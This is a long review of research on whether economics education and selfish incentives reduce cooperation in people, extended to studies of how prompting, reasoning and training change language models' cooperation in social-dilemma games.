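Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, applied a similar method to donation records at the University of Washington. They found that economics majors gave less than other students because less generous students chose the subject, and they found no sign that the courses reduced majors' giving further. Students in other majors, however, gave less after taking economics courses.

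A blog post by Guptara (2011) reports that these students' likelihood of giving fell by 2% after an introductory microeconomics course and by between 3.7% and 7.9% after an intermediate one. A training effect could explain the larger drop after the more advanced course, but so could selection, if the non-majors who go on to intermediate microeconomics are an unusual group, such as students who have just decided on a career in business.

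Majors may differ from non-majors because they arrived already holding the views their courses teach, or because they gave so rarely that their giving had little room to fall. The contrast may also be partly chance. A clear effect in one group and no clear effect in the other doesn't establish that the effects differ, because the second estimate may just be less precise.

Who received the students' donations matters even more here than in Zurich. According to Offsetting Behaviour, an economics blog, one recipient was WashPIRG, an activist group that campaigned for consumer protection and a "fair, sustainable economy". The other lobbied the government over tuition fees, financial aid and university funding. A student might leave an economics course just as generous as before but less convinced that such campaigns do any good.

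Bauman answered criticism of this kind in a comment on The Big Questions' *Alas, Poor Yoram* (2011), pointing out that the Zurich funds went to needy and foreign students and that economists gave less there too. That is a fair reply about the gap between economists and others, but it doesn't support a training effect, because Frey and Meier found none in Zurich.

### A semester of microeconomics with money at stake

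In *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (2019), Daniele Girardi, Sai Madhurika Mamunuru, Simon Halliday and Samuel Bowles measured social preferences more directly. They listed three ways a course might make students more selfish. Students might copy the self-interested person in the models, or gain "moral wiggle room", an excuse for selfish choices they already wanted to make. They might also adjust their values to fit what they study, to avoid the discomfort of a conflict between the two.

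*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) surveyed students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst online at the beginning and end of a semester. Of the 295 students enrolled in four intermediate microeconomics courses and one nutrition course, 207 completed both surveys. They played a trust game and a dictator game with charities as recipients, both for real money. They could also earn money by correctly guessing how others would play, so the study measured their beliefs about others separately from their own values.

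The economics students began the semester with a much more favourable view of markets than the nutrition students. They were also slightly less generous and, according to extracts from the paper in Conversable Economist, slightly more inclined to reciprocate. Their generosity, reciprocity and beliefs about others then changed about as much as the nutrition students' did, and the content of their particular economics course made no difference. The only sizeable change was that economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive statement about immigration, and Girardi treats this result as inconclusive.

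With 207 students, the study could have missed a small fall in giving. As a rough guide, suppose half the students took economics, their answers in the two surveys were moderately consistent (a correlation of 0.5), and gifts out of £10 had a standard deviation of £2.50. A 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.27 standard deviations, or 70p, on either side of the estimate. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of about £1, but only about a one in seven chance of detecting a fall of 30p.

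The 17-point gap in defection between economics majors and others in the 1993 prisoner's dilemma experiment was about a third of a standard deviation. Girardi and colleagues would probably have detected an effect that large from one semester. But one semester of a degree might plausibly produce only a quarter of the gap, which they would usually have missed. Students in an intermediate course have also normally taken an introductory one, so their first exposure to the self-interest model came before the first survey.

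Girardi suggests that one course may have too little influence, or that students understand economics isn't only about selfishness. Markets also depend on honesty and goodwill between strangers, as Adam Smith argued. Yezer and colleagues had reported that most of their own students arrived believing every trade has a winner and a loser. They suggested that learning both sides can gain might make students more cooperative.

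### Judges on an economics course

Two studies of professionals find much clearer changes, in decisions with far larger consequences. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) examined the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which taught an intensive economics course to almost half of American federal judges between 1976 and 1999. The course lasted two to three weeks, according to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*, and both Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas attended.

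Ash and colleagues compared the same judges' decisions before and after the course. Selection is less of a worry than with students, because the course attracted judges of all backgrounds, was often oversubscribed and admitted applicants in the order they applied. After attending, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. In a 2022 version of the paper, Ash and colleagues also reported that the judges favoured laxer enforcement of competition law.

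A 2017 draft reports that after the Supreme Court gave judges more sentencing discretion in *U.S. v. Booker* (2005), judges who had attended the economics training gave sentences 20%, or ten months, longer than other judges did. This is weaker evidence than the before-and-after results. The training period covered by the study ended years before *Booker*, so the figure mainly compares judges who had attended with judges who had not.

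None of these outcomes measures selfishness, because a judge gains nothing personally from a longer sentence or a defeat for a regulator. The judges more likely changed their beliefs about what deters crime or what regulation costs. The draft reports that phrases such as "optimal deterrence" moved from one area of law to another, so the judges do seem to have applied what they learned beyond the cases that economics usually covers. But people can apply ideas more widely without any change in how much they care about others.

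### Managers with business degrees

Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, studied firms that appointed a chief executive with a business degree for the first time, 1,300 of them in the United States and 2,366 in Denmark. They compared these firms with similar ones whose managers never had business degrees. Five years after the appointment:

- American workers earned 6.2% less than they otherwise would have, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 11.1%.
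- Danish workers who stayed with their firm earned 2.7% less, with an interval from about 1.3% to 4.1%.
- The share of the firm's output that went to workers was about 5 percentage points lower in the United States and 3 in Denmark.

Pay mostly grew more slowly rather than falling. Profits rose, but sales, investment and employment did not improve. The two groups of firms had followed similar paths before the appointments, which supports the parallel trends assumption. Acemoglu and colleagues found similar effects when the previous manager had retired or died, which makes it less likely that the effects arose because struggling firms had hired managers to cut costs.

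They also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a Danish firm's products rose. A 10% rise in output per worker came with a 1.7% rise in hourly wages under managers without business degrees, but wages hardly moved under managers with business degrees. When foreign demand fell, neither kind of manager cut wages.

This is strong evidence about the effect of appointing such a manager, but Acemoglu and colleagues observed firms before and after the appointment. They didn't observe managers before and after business school, so people who were already less inclined to share profits may have been more likely to study business. In a 2022 version, they used the influence of role models on students' choice of degree to argue that education was responsible. In the 2025 version, they leave that question to a companion paper, but report larger effects for Danish managers who graduated after 1980,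 when business schools put more emphasis on returns to shareholders. Earnings per worker fell by 3.6% under these managers and by 1.1% under earlier graduates.

This outcome is closer to selfishness than a judge's sentence is, because managers with business degrees were paid 2.5% more in the United States and 9.7% more in Denmark. But most of the gain went to shareholders. A manager who believes the job is to serve shareholders could hold down wages out of duty while still being generous with their own money. Danish managers with economics degrees had no similar effect on wages, so the result is poor evidence that the self-interest model as economists teach it makes people less cooperative.

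### Why the findings differ

The results for students conflict less than the studies' headline claims do. If Guptara's percentages are percentage points, most of the range for the Washington non-majors falls within the interval consistent with the Zurich data after four semesters. All the student studies are consistent with a training effect of a few points, and also with no effect on majors.

The effect of training may depend more on how closely it relates to the decision than on how long it lasts. Most students in these studies took one or two courses between measurements, which could explain the weak results, but the judges changed after two or three weeks. The judges were learning arguments that applied directly to decisions they made every week, whereas a microeconomics student who learns about supply curves has no obvious reason to treat a charity differently.

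Questionnaires also can't distinguish a student who has become less honest from one who has become more candid or more pessimistic about strangers. Paid games and donations avoid some of this problem, and the best such evidence on economics majors shows no training effect. The use of real money doesn't fully explain the difference in results, however, because Bauman and Rose found their effect in real donations. Small donations are also a weak test, because someone may keep giving $3 to a student fund out of habit after becoming noticeably tougher in negotiations.

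Finally, economics may have the least effect on people who choose to study it. The Washington majors, the Zurich economics students and the Amherst students had all chosen the subject, and many had probably come across its main ideas already. The clearer changes were in non-majors and in judges of every political background. This explanation fits only loosely, because the judges had also applied for their course, and it rests on a few studies that differ in many other ways. If it is right, economics should have its largest effect on people who would never have chosen it, which researchers can test by randomly assigning who is exposed to it.

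## Experiments that expose people to economic ideas or selfish incentives

Some experimenters have randomly chosen who reads an economics lesson or plays a game that rewards selfishness, which removes the selection effect. These experiments are the closest human counterpart to training copies of one language model in different ways. Their main weakness is that most expose people for only minutes and test them minutes later.

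### A lesson in selfish play

Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018), in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, had 276 students at Santa Clara University play the ultimatum game, dictator game, prisoner's dilemma and public goods game twice within an hour. The students played for real money and learned no results until the end. Between the two rounds, each student read one of three lessons on a computer screen, chosen at random:

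- 87 students read how people should play if everyone is self-interested and tries to maximise their own payment. The lesson worked through the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma on this basis.
- 89 students read how people actually play, for example that proposers in one experiment offered about 45% of their money.
- 100 students, the control group, read how economists describe games, with no advice on playing them and no information about how others had played.

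The table compares the self-interest lesson with the control lesson. Players divided or contributed from $20, except in the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Self-interest lesson, before and after | Control lesson, before and after | Extra change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer | $8.76, $4.70 | $8.37, $7.76 | −$3.45 | −$4.59 to −$2.31 |
| Dictator's gift | $4.89, $3.10 | $5.07, $4.72 | −$1.43 | −$2.41 to −$0.45 |
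| Defection in the prisoner's dilemma | 59%, 82% | 63%, 74% | +12 points | 0 to +24 points |
| Public goods contribution | $6.99, $5.99 | $6.83, $6.45 | −$0.62 | −$1.76 to +$0.52 |

The dictator game matters most here. The lesson didn't cover it, so the fall in gifts is a small example of the lesson's effect spreading to a new situation. Pessimism about other people is a poor explanation for the fall, because a dictator doesn't need to predict what the recipient will do. Espín and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that training effects appear mainly in games where expectations about others matter, but the fall in dictators' gifts doesn't fit that pattern.

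The larger fall in ultimatum offers is easier to explain by beliefs. Students had just read that a responder always earns more by accepting, so they had reason to expect responders to accept low offers. But responders accepted only 66% of this group's offers after the lesson, down from 82% before it. The proposers ended up earning about as much as those in the control group, while the responders earned less.

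Students who read about how people actually play hardly changed their behaviour relative to the control group. This shows that the content of the self-interest lesson mattered, not just reading about economics and playing again. But it doesn't rule out that students were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. The self-interest lesson was headed "How to play games such as those you just played", and students then played the same games again, so many could reasonably have taken the lesson as an instruction.

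Ifcher and Zarghamee kept contact with the experimenters to a minimum, and argue that teachers put similar pressure on students in ordinary classes. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a model of a classroom, but it doesn't help establish whether selfishness spreads to other settings, since a student who plays selfishly to satisfy a teacher may behave quite differently with a flatmate.

A comparison with students' earlier education also suggests that the lesson worked partly as a reminder. Before reading anything, students who had taken an economics course at the university gave $1.40 less as dictators than those who hadn't. One short lesson reduced gifts by about as much. If such lessons permanently changed people's values, students who had already studied economics or game theory should have responded less to another one. After the self-interest lesson, they cut their gifts by $1.63,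 compared with $1.93 among the others. The 30-cent difference has a standard error of 80 cents, so this is only a rough check.

### Texts about greed and puzzles with economic words

Wang, Malhotra and Murnighan (2011), in *Economics Education and Greed*, measured attitudes instead of behaviour. They randomly gave 92 undergraduates who had never taken an economics course a famous economist's commentary on the benefits of self-interest, on its harms, or on the economy of Malaysia. The students summarised the text and rated the morality of greed on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 4.48 after the favourable text, 3.35 after the hostile one and 3.76 after the one about Malaysia.

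Wang and colleagues concluded that reading a short statement in favour of self-interest could make greed more morally acceptable. However, the significant difference they report is between the favourable and hostile texts, and part of it may come from the hostile text lowering ratings of greed's acceptability. Those ratings were 0.72 points higher after the favourable text than after a neutral text about Malaysia. Judging by the published tests, 27 students read the favourable text and 38 the neutral one, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 points lower to 1.6 points higher. The texts also made no clear difference to how useful students thought greed was for profits or innovation.

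In a separate comparison without random assignment, students who had just left an economics class kept $7.80 of $10 in a dictator game, and those who had just left an education class kept $6.26. Selection could explain this gap, and so could the timing, because the economics students had spent the previous hour thinking about economics.

Even isolated words may affect how people behave. Conversable Economist's *Does Economics Make You a Bad Person* (2014) describes an experiment by Andrew Molinsky, Adam Grant and Joshua Margolis (2012), in which executives unscrambled sentences containing economic words and then expressed less compassion in a letter giving someone bad news. They felt less empathy, and those who did feel it worried that showing it would be unprofessional. Conversable Economist notes that a sceptic could say the executives would have delivered the same bad news anyway. Writing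 a colder letter also differs from making a selfish decision, because the writer gains nothing by it.

This method, called priming, uses a cue to bring certain ideas to mind just before a decision. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many priming results, so a finding of this kind needs replication before it counts as strong evidence.

*Large Effects of Small Cues* offers more recent evidence from larger samples. Students in Israel and the United States spent five minutes looking for 15 words in a puzzle. Half looked for neutral words such as "umbrella", and half looked for economic words such as "inflation" and "monopoly". They then answered Rubinstein's question about how many of a firm's 196 workers to keep when profits are falling.

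The 544 Israeli students kept about 11 fewer workers after the economic puzzle, and the 99 American students kept about 10 fewer. This is equivalent to one student in four moving down one option, from keeping 144 workers to keeping 100. In another experiment, words such as "solidarity" and "charity" led students to keep about 8 to 10 more workers than neutral words did. The puzzles affected economics students and other students by similar amounts.

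Nobody's pay depended on these answers. In a small third experiment, economic words with more pleasant associations had a weaker effect, so some of the original effect may have come from the words being unpleasant rather than economic.

As in Rubinstein's survey, the students may also have been playing the part of a manager. *Large Effects of Small Cues* describes an earlier experiment by Brosig and colleagues (2010) that used the same question. Students laid off fewer workers if they read that the vice president making the decision was about to retire. That detail changed the role they were playing and was unrelated to their own values. An economic word puzzle could similarly make the question seem more like a business problem.

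### Games that reward cooperation or defection

In the experiments described so far, people read about self-interest or saw words associated with it. In *Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016), people learned from experience which choice earned them more. This is the nearest human equivalent to reinforcement learning on a social dilemma.

In their first experiment, 96 people at a Harvard laboratory played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. The moves were labelled A and B. After each round, the computer either continued the game with the same partner or moved the player on to a new one. In some sessions the rules favoured cooperation, and in others they favoured defection:

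| | Cooperation pays | Defection pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |
| One defects alone | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 6 for the defector, 0 for the other |
| Chance of another round with the same partner | 7/8 | 1/8 |

Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game. When cooperating is the better choice, defecting gains you 1 point now but loses you 3 points in every later round. The game has a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, so you can expect seven more rounds and an average loss of 21 points. When defecting is the better choice, it gains you 2 points now, and you can expect only one seventh of another round, so the average loss is about 0.4 points.

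People quickly learned whether cooperation or defection paid. Over roughly 50 rounds, they cooperated about 71% of the time when cooperation paid and 15% when defection paid. Peysakhovich and Rand gave more starting money to the group in which defection paid, so that neither group would finish much richer and be more generous for that reason.

Everyone then anonymously played a public goods game, a trust game, a dictator game and an ultimatum game, once each. They saw no results between games, and their earlier partners' behaviour no longer mattered.

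- Dictators gave away 22.7% of their money after the cooperative games and 9.5% after the games that rewarded defection.
- Trustees returned 33.7% of the money they held after the cooperative games and 22.1% after the others.
- Trustors who had been through the cooperative games expected to get 48 units back, while those from the other group expected 33.

The last result shows that beliefs about other people had changed. The dictators' gifts suggest that something besides these beliefs had changed too, although a dictator might still have been less willing to help a recipient who had probably been defecting a few minutes earlier.

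To test this, Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version with 237 Americans, in which dictators knew that the recipients had never played the earlier games. Dictators gave 27.4% after the cooperative games and 16.5% after the others. This makes both reciprocity and a fluke in the first sample less likely explanations. The replication is especially useful because the first experiment randomly assigned whole sessions, not individuals, and had only six sessions, so one unusually selfish group could have affected its results.

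In another laboratory experiment, 122 people could pay to reduce a stranger's earnings after seeing how that person had treated somebody else. Those who had played the cooperative games spent more on punishing selfish behaviour. People who had played the games that rewarded defection also agreed less with the statement that "most people can be trusted", in the laboratory and online. These results are hard to explain as people simply repeating a habit, since paying to punish a stranger is different from choosing A or B.

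#### Who carried the behaviour over

Peysakhovich and Rand thought that rewarded behaviour becomes a default, which people follow unless they stop to think. To test this, they gave participants three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, participants had to work out Adam's age, given that his and Mark's ages add up to 28 and that Mark is 20 years older. The answer is 4, but many people think of 8.

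In the first experiment, people from the cooperative games gave significantly more among the 65 who got at least one problem wrong, but the difference was not significant among the 31 who got all three right. The punishment experiment showed the same pattern. This supports the idea of a default, though 31 people are too few to show that careful thinkers were unaffected. People who do well on such problems also differ in other ways, such as mathematical ability and perhaps familiarity with experiments.

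#### The missing baseline

Peysakhovich and Rand did not test a group that had played neither kind of game. The dictator results could mean that rewarding defection more than halved people's generosity, that rewarding cooperation more than doubled it, or something in between. They predicted that people in countries with strong institutions, such as the United States, would normally behave like the cooperative group. If so, most of the difference between the groups came from rewarding defection. But the claim that selfish incentives made people less cooperative than they had been depends on this prediction, which they did not test.

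Earlier experiments, which Peysakhovich and Rand review, give mixed results. Herz and Taubinsky (2013) found that experience of highly competitive markets made people much less concerned with fairness in the ultimatum game, and that this effect lasted. Cooper and Stockman (2011) found only small, brief effects from experience with rules that emphasised different kinds of fairness. Bohnet and Huck (2004) found that people behaved no differently in a later one-off trust game whether they had first played repeatedly with one partner or with a series of strangers. Behaviour can therefore carry over from one game to another, but this seems to depend heavily on what people practise and how researchers test them.

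### The name of the game

Changing a game's name can reduce cooperation, even without any lesson or practice. *Large Effects of Small Cues* reports that people in a study by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) were significantly more likely to defect in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Wall Street Game" than when it was called the "Community Game".

The name may have changed how much players expected each other to cooperate, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Someone who values mutual cooperation can still defect if they expect less of it from the other player, and "Wall Street" could plausibly lower that expectation, particularly if each player knows the other has seen the name too. Players might also infer from the name which behaviour is appropriate, as people at a poker table understand that bluffing is fine.

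If a two-word label can increase defection, then more defection straight after an economics lesson is weak evidence that the lesson changed anyone's values. In the dictator game, the recipient makes no choice, so a lesson can't affect giving by changing what students expect the other player to do. But it can still change what behaviour they think is appropriate. A student who has just read about maximising payments may see the game as another exercise in doing so.

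### How long the effects last

None of these experiments shows that a single exposure still affects behaviour the next day. Ifcher and Zarghamee say they don't know how long their effect lasts, and *Large Effects of Small Cues* distinguishes priming, which fades quickly, from training that could shape a student's views permanently. PsyPost's *The concept of homo economicus inhibits people's sense of trust* reports another effect of brief exposure to the self-interest model, but the researchers measured only survey answers.

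Evidence from longer courses gives some reason to expect the effect of a single lesson to fade. If each lesson permanently reduced students' gifts by even a few cents, a semester of lessons should have reduced them substantially, but Girardi and colleagues found no sign of a large drop among their economics students.

Detecting small effects that fade also requires large samples. If the $1.43 fall in dictators' gifts halved every day, it would be about 18 cents after three days. Ifcher and Zarghamee would then have needed more than 11,000 students in the two groups, instead of 187, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

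New experience can also erase an effect. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two studies, by Duffy and Ochs (2009) and by Fréchette and Yuksel (2013), in which people moved from repeated games that supported cooperation to games that didn't. Cooperation dropped sharply at the change, to slightly above its eventual level, then declined further as people adapted. Peysakhovich and Rand's own participants got no feedback in the later games, so they couldn't learn that their old habit no longer benefited them. Their results may therefore show carry-over at its strongest.

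A short-lived effect can still matter if people are exposed repeatedly. Peysakhovich and Rand argue that real workplaces and countries reward cooperation or defection every day, which would keep renewing the habit. A brief effect can also matter by changing how a group starts out. Two players using tit for tat will keep cooperating if both start by cooperating, but one selfish opening move can reduce their cooperation long after its cause has gone.

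Laboratory lessons also leave out the influence of classmates. Grant suggests that economics students may become more extreme by spending time with peers who already believe in self-interest, since like-minded groups tend to move further in the direction they started. A student reading alone at a screen misses this influence, so a one-hour experiment could understate the effect of a degree even if it overstates the effect of a single lesson.

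These experiments probably differ most from fine-tuning in how long their effects last. A student who plays a dictator game minutes after a lesson still has the lesson in mind, much like a language model that has the lesson in its prompt. A fine-tuned model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, so an effect that a student would lose within days could remain for as long as the model is used.

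## How cooperative existing language models are

Training a model on self-interest can make it less cooperative only if it cooperated to begin with. Findings on whether off-the-shelf models cooperate vary widely. In one-off prisoner's dilemmas, one model cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and another in none.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary chat models from the same companies. Each model played each game 100 times. The table lists the chat model's result first. The first two columns show how often the models cooperated, and the last shows the average share they gave away in the dictator game.

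| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 (OpenAI) | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking (Google) | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek V3, then R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

The reasoning version was less cooperative in every pair and every game. But o1 was far from purely selfish. It still gave away 42% in the dictator game and gave nothing in only 16% of trials. Its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have collapsed more because of what it expected the other player to do, or how it interpreted the task, than because it was indifferent to other people's outcomes.

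Li and Shirado also let the models pay to punish a player who had treated somebody else badly. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its chat model. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models punished less than their chat models in some games and more in others.

In a ten-round public goods game, groups of four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on.

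Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Corrupted by Reasoning: Reasoning Language Models Become Free-Riders in Public Goods Games*. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, cite both papers as evidence that the way developers now train reasoning models makes the models less cooperative.

### Pairs that share a model

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o can't establish the effect of training a model to reason, because the two models may differ in many other ways. Comparing economists with historians to find the effect of an economics degree has the same problem.

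The Claude comparison is much closer, because it uses one model with its thinking mode off and then on. With thinking on, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by only 4 points, though dictator gifts fell by 9. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps, its cooperation fell much further, from 96% when it answered directly to 33% with 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Some of the fall may therefore have come from GPT-4o making its own payoff the goal of the game.

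Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in ten-round games. It provides two more comparisons of the same model with and without thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. The published figures imply that thinking changed cooperation by between −5 and +4 percentage points for Claude, and between −6 and +2 for Gemini. Thinking may reduce cooperation less in repeated games because a selfish player who thinks ahead can see that cooperating is in its interest.

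All these comparisons hold the weights fixed, so they measure the effect of writing out reasoning, not of being trained to reason. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, which makes them more useful for studying the effect of training. V3 already defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so R1 had little room to defect more, but R1's gifts in the dictator game were 21 points lower. In Affonso's repeated games, however, R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (37% against 31%). The two models' later training also differed in ways other than reasoning, so even this pair is not a properly matched comparison.

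### Repetition and stated goals

Tewolde and colleagues found that nearly all the newer models they tested defected in one-off games, whether or not they reasoned first. The newer models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and about 20% of the time in a public goods game.

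The same models cooperated much more when they played repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose from about 10% in the one-off game to 77% in the repeated game. These rates are calculated from the average scores, which were 1.10 and 1.77. In this version of the game, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, and both players get 1 point if they both defect, so the average score is 1 plus the share of cooperative choices. The same calculation for the public goods game gives a rise from about 3% to 33%.

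This rise is weak evidence about social preferences, because repetition gives even selfish players a reason to cooperate. The most common justifications in the models' written reasoning were maximising their own points and playing an equilibrium strategy.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation depended heavily on the setting. It cooperated in the first round of all of Affonso's repeated games but nearly always defected in the one-off games of Tewolde and colleagues. In the tenth round of the repeated games, known in advance to be the last, it still cooperated 32% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth, much as a selfish player's would.

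The prompts also differed. Tewolde and colleagues told every model that its objective was to maximise its total points, whereas Affonso's example prompt contains only the rules and a request for a choice. A model that obeys an instruction to maximise its own points will defect in a one-off dilemma, no matter how much weight it would otherwise give the other player's outcome. A test with such an instruction is therefore a poor measure of what a model does when nobody has given it a selfish goal. Game theorists do have a good reason to include the instruction, because without it the points may not capture what a player is trying to achieve.

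In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a stated goal. Six copies of a model started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every copy could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool, which had a target of 120 units. If the group missed the target, a catastrophe might destroy everyone's remaining units. The researchers varied the chance of this from zero to certainty.

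With no risk of catastrophe, a contribution was wasted, since the pool paid nothing back to anyone. Four of the five models contributed anyway. Rewriting the prompt in neutral language didn't change this. When Huynh and colleagues added to the neutral prompt that only the player's own final cash mattered, most models contributed less.

This is good evidence that a sentence in the prompt can make a model look more selfish without any training. It also casts doubt on whether some of the high cooperation rates reflect generosity, since these models also wasted money that nobody received. They may habitually choose whatever looks cooperative, or pay the equal share that the original prompt implied.

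Familiarity with the textbook answer is a weaker explanation for the conflict. Tewolde and colleagues left out the games' names and labelled the moves with neutral codes, although a model can still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs alone. But the newer models also defected in the traveller's dilemma, a less common game in which two players each name a price and the player with the lower price gets a bonus. So they can probably work out the selfish answer without having memorised it.

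GPT-4o's results show several of these influences at once. It cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but in about half of those run by Tewolde and colleagues. The latter gave it a goal, told it to reason step by step and asked it for probabilities instead of a single move. It sometimes recognised that defecting was better but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

### Companies and generations

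Across all of Affonso's cooperation games, which included four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that the company that made a model is a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or ability to reason.

The ranking is less reliable than it looks because the models faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played both each other and simple programs such as tit for tat. Nine more expensive models, including Opus 4.6, played only the programs, and only once in each condition. Opponents affect the results because most of the models respond strongly to what their opponent does. Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent had defected.

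In 72% of the rounds that Opus 4.6 played, its opponent had cooperated in the previous round, compared with 50% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. If Opus 4.6 had faced the same mix of opponent moves as Haiku, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time after the first round, compared with Haiku's 37%, and the gap between them would be about 12 points instead of 32. This adjustment probably overcorrects, because a cooperative model also draws more cooperation from its opponents.

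Newer models aren't consistently more or less cooperative than older ones either. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. But among its larger models, GPT-4.1 cooperated 54% of the time, GPT-5.3 23% and GPT-5.4 48%. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Researchers therefore can't assume that a new model has the same baseline cooperation rate as the one it replaced.

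### Model families before and after further training

Among existing studies, *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of training's effects. It followed seven families of small open models through three stages: a base model that has only learned to predict text, the same model fine-tuned on example answers, and that model trained further on people's preferences or on rewards. Because each stage builds on the one before, comparing stages within a family largely rules out model size and original training data as explanations for any differences.

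Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and a goal of maximising long-run points. On average, base models contributed 58% of the time in the public goods game when they could see the last 40 rounds, and models from both later stages contributed about 37%. The average hides very different changes:

| Model family | Base model | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
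|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% |

Three families account for the whole fall. In the other four, the final model contributed more than the base model. The base models in those three families contributed almost every time, regardless of what a contribution was worth. They may have been continuing the pattern of earlier moves in the prompt. If so, later training replaced pattern copying rather than a concern for others.

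The evidence for a real decline in cooperation is stronger in a game about sharing a limited resource, where the final model showed less restraint than the base model in all seven model families. But the final model has learned to follow instructions, so it may only be following the stated goal of earning points more closely.

Liu and colleagues mainly studied how models respond to past play. Showing a model the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 point for base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples and 11 points after the final training stage. This may be because trained models stop cooperating after a defection and are slow to resume. If so, a one-off test could miss a change that appears only over many rounds.

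DeepSeekMath is the most instructive family for the question of selfish training. Its last stage was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and had nothing to do with other people's interests, yet its contributions fell from 36% to 4%. This is one family, and contributions rose in others. But if training on mathematics can lower contributions by 32 percentage points, a similar fall after training on selfish play would not show that the selfish content was responsible, unless contributions fell much less in a control copy trained on equally mathematical material.

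### Models that already defect

A low initial cooperation rate can hide the effect of selfish training. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, so training could lower that rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. A researcher who trained it on selfish play and found no change might wrongly conclude that such training is harmless.

Small changes near zero are also hard to detect. If training cuts a model's cooperation rate by two thirds, from 60% to 20%, a researcher needs about 20 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the rate falls by the same proportion from 3% to 1%, the researcher needs about 760 trials of each.

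A model that rarely cooperates in one game may still have room to become less cooperative in another. DeepSeek V3 almost always defected in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma but gave away nearly half its money in the dictator game, so selfish training could still have visibly reduced its giving. The prompt also affects how far cooperation can fall. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which without that training cooperated about 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma but only about 50% when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its points.

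## Rewarding a model for winning social dilemmas

The most direct test of whether selfish play spreads to other settings comes from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, by Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans. They used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then gave it the dictator game, a measure called social value orientation and a questionnaire about narcissism. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training. Peysakhovich and Rand found a similar effect in people, who gave less in the dictator game after playing games that rewarded defection than after games that rewarded cooperation.

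Whether defecting earns more points depends on the opponent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting for ten rounds against someone who always cooperates earns 50 points, while cooperating earns 30. Against tit for tat, cooperating earns more. Rewarding a model for its own points should therefore teach it to cooperate with a partner who retaliates. Since this model learned to defect, its opponent probably retaliated little or not at all.

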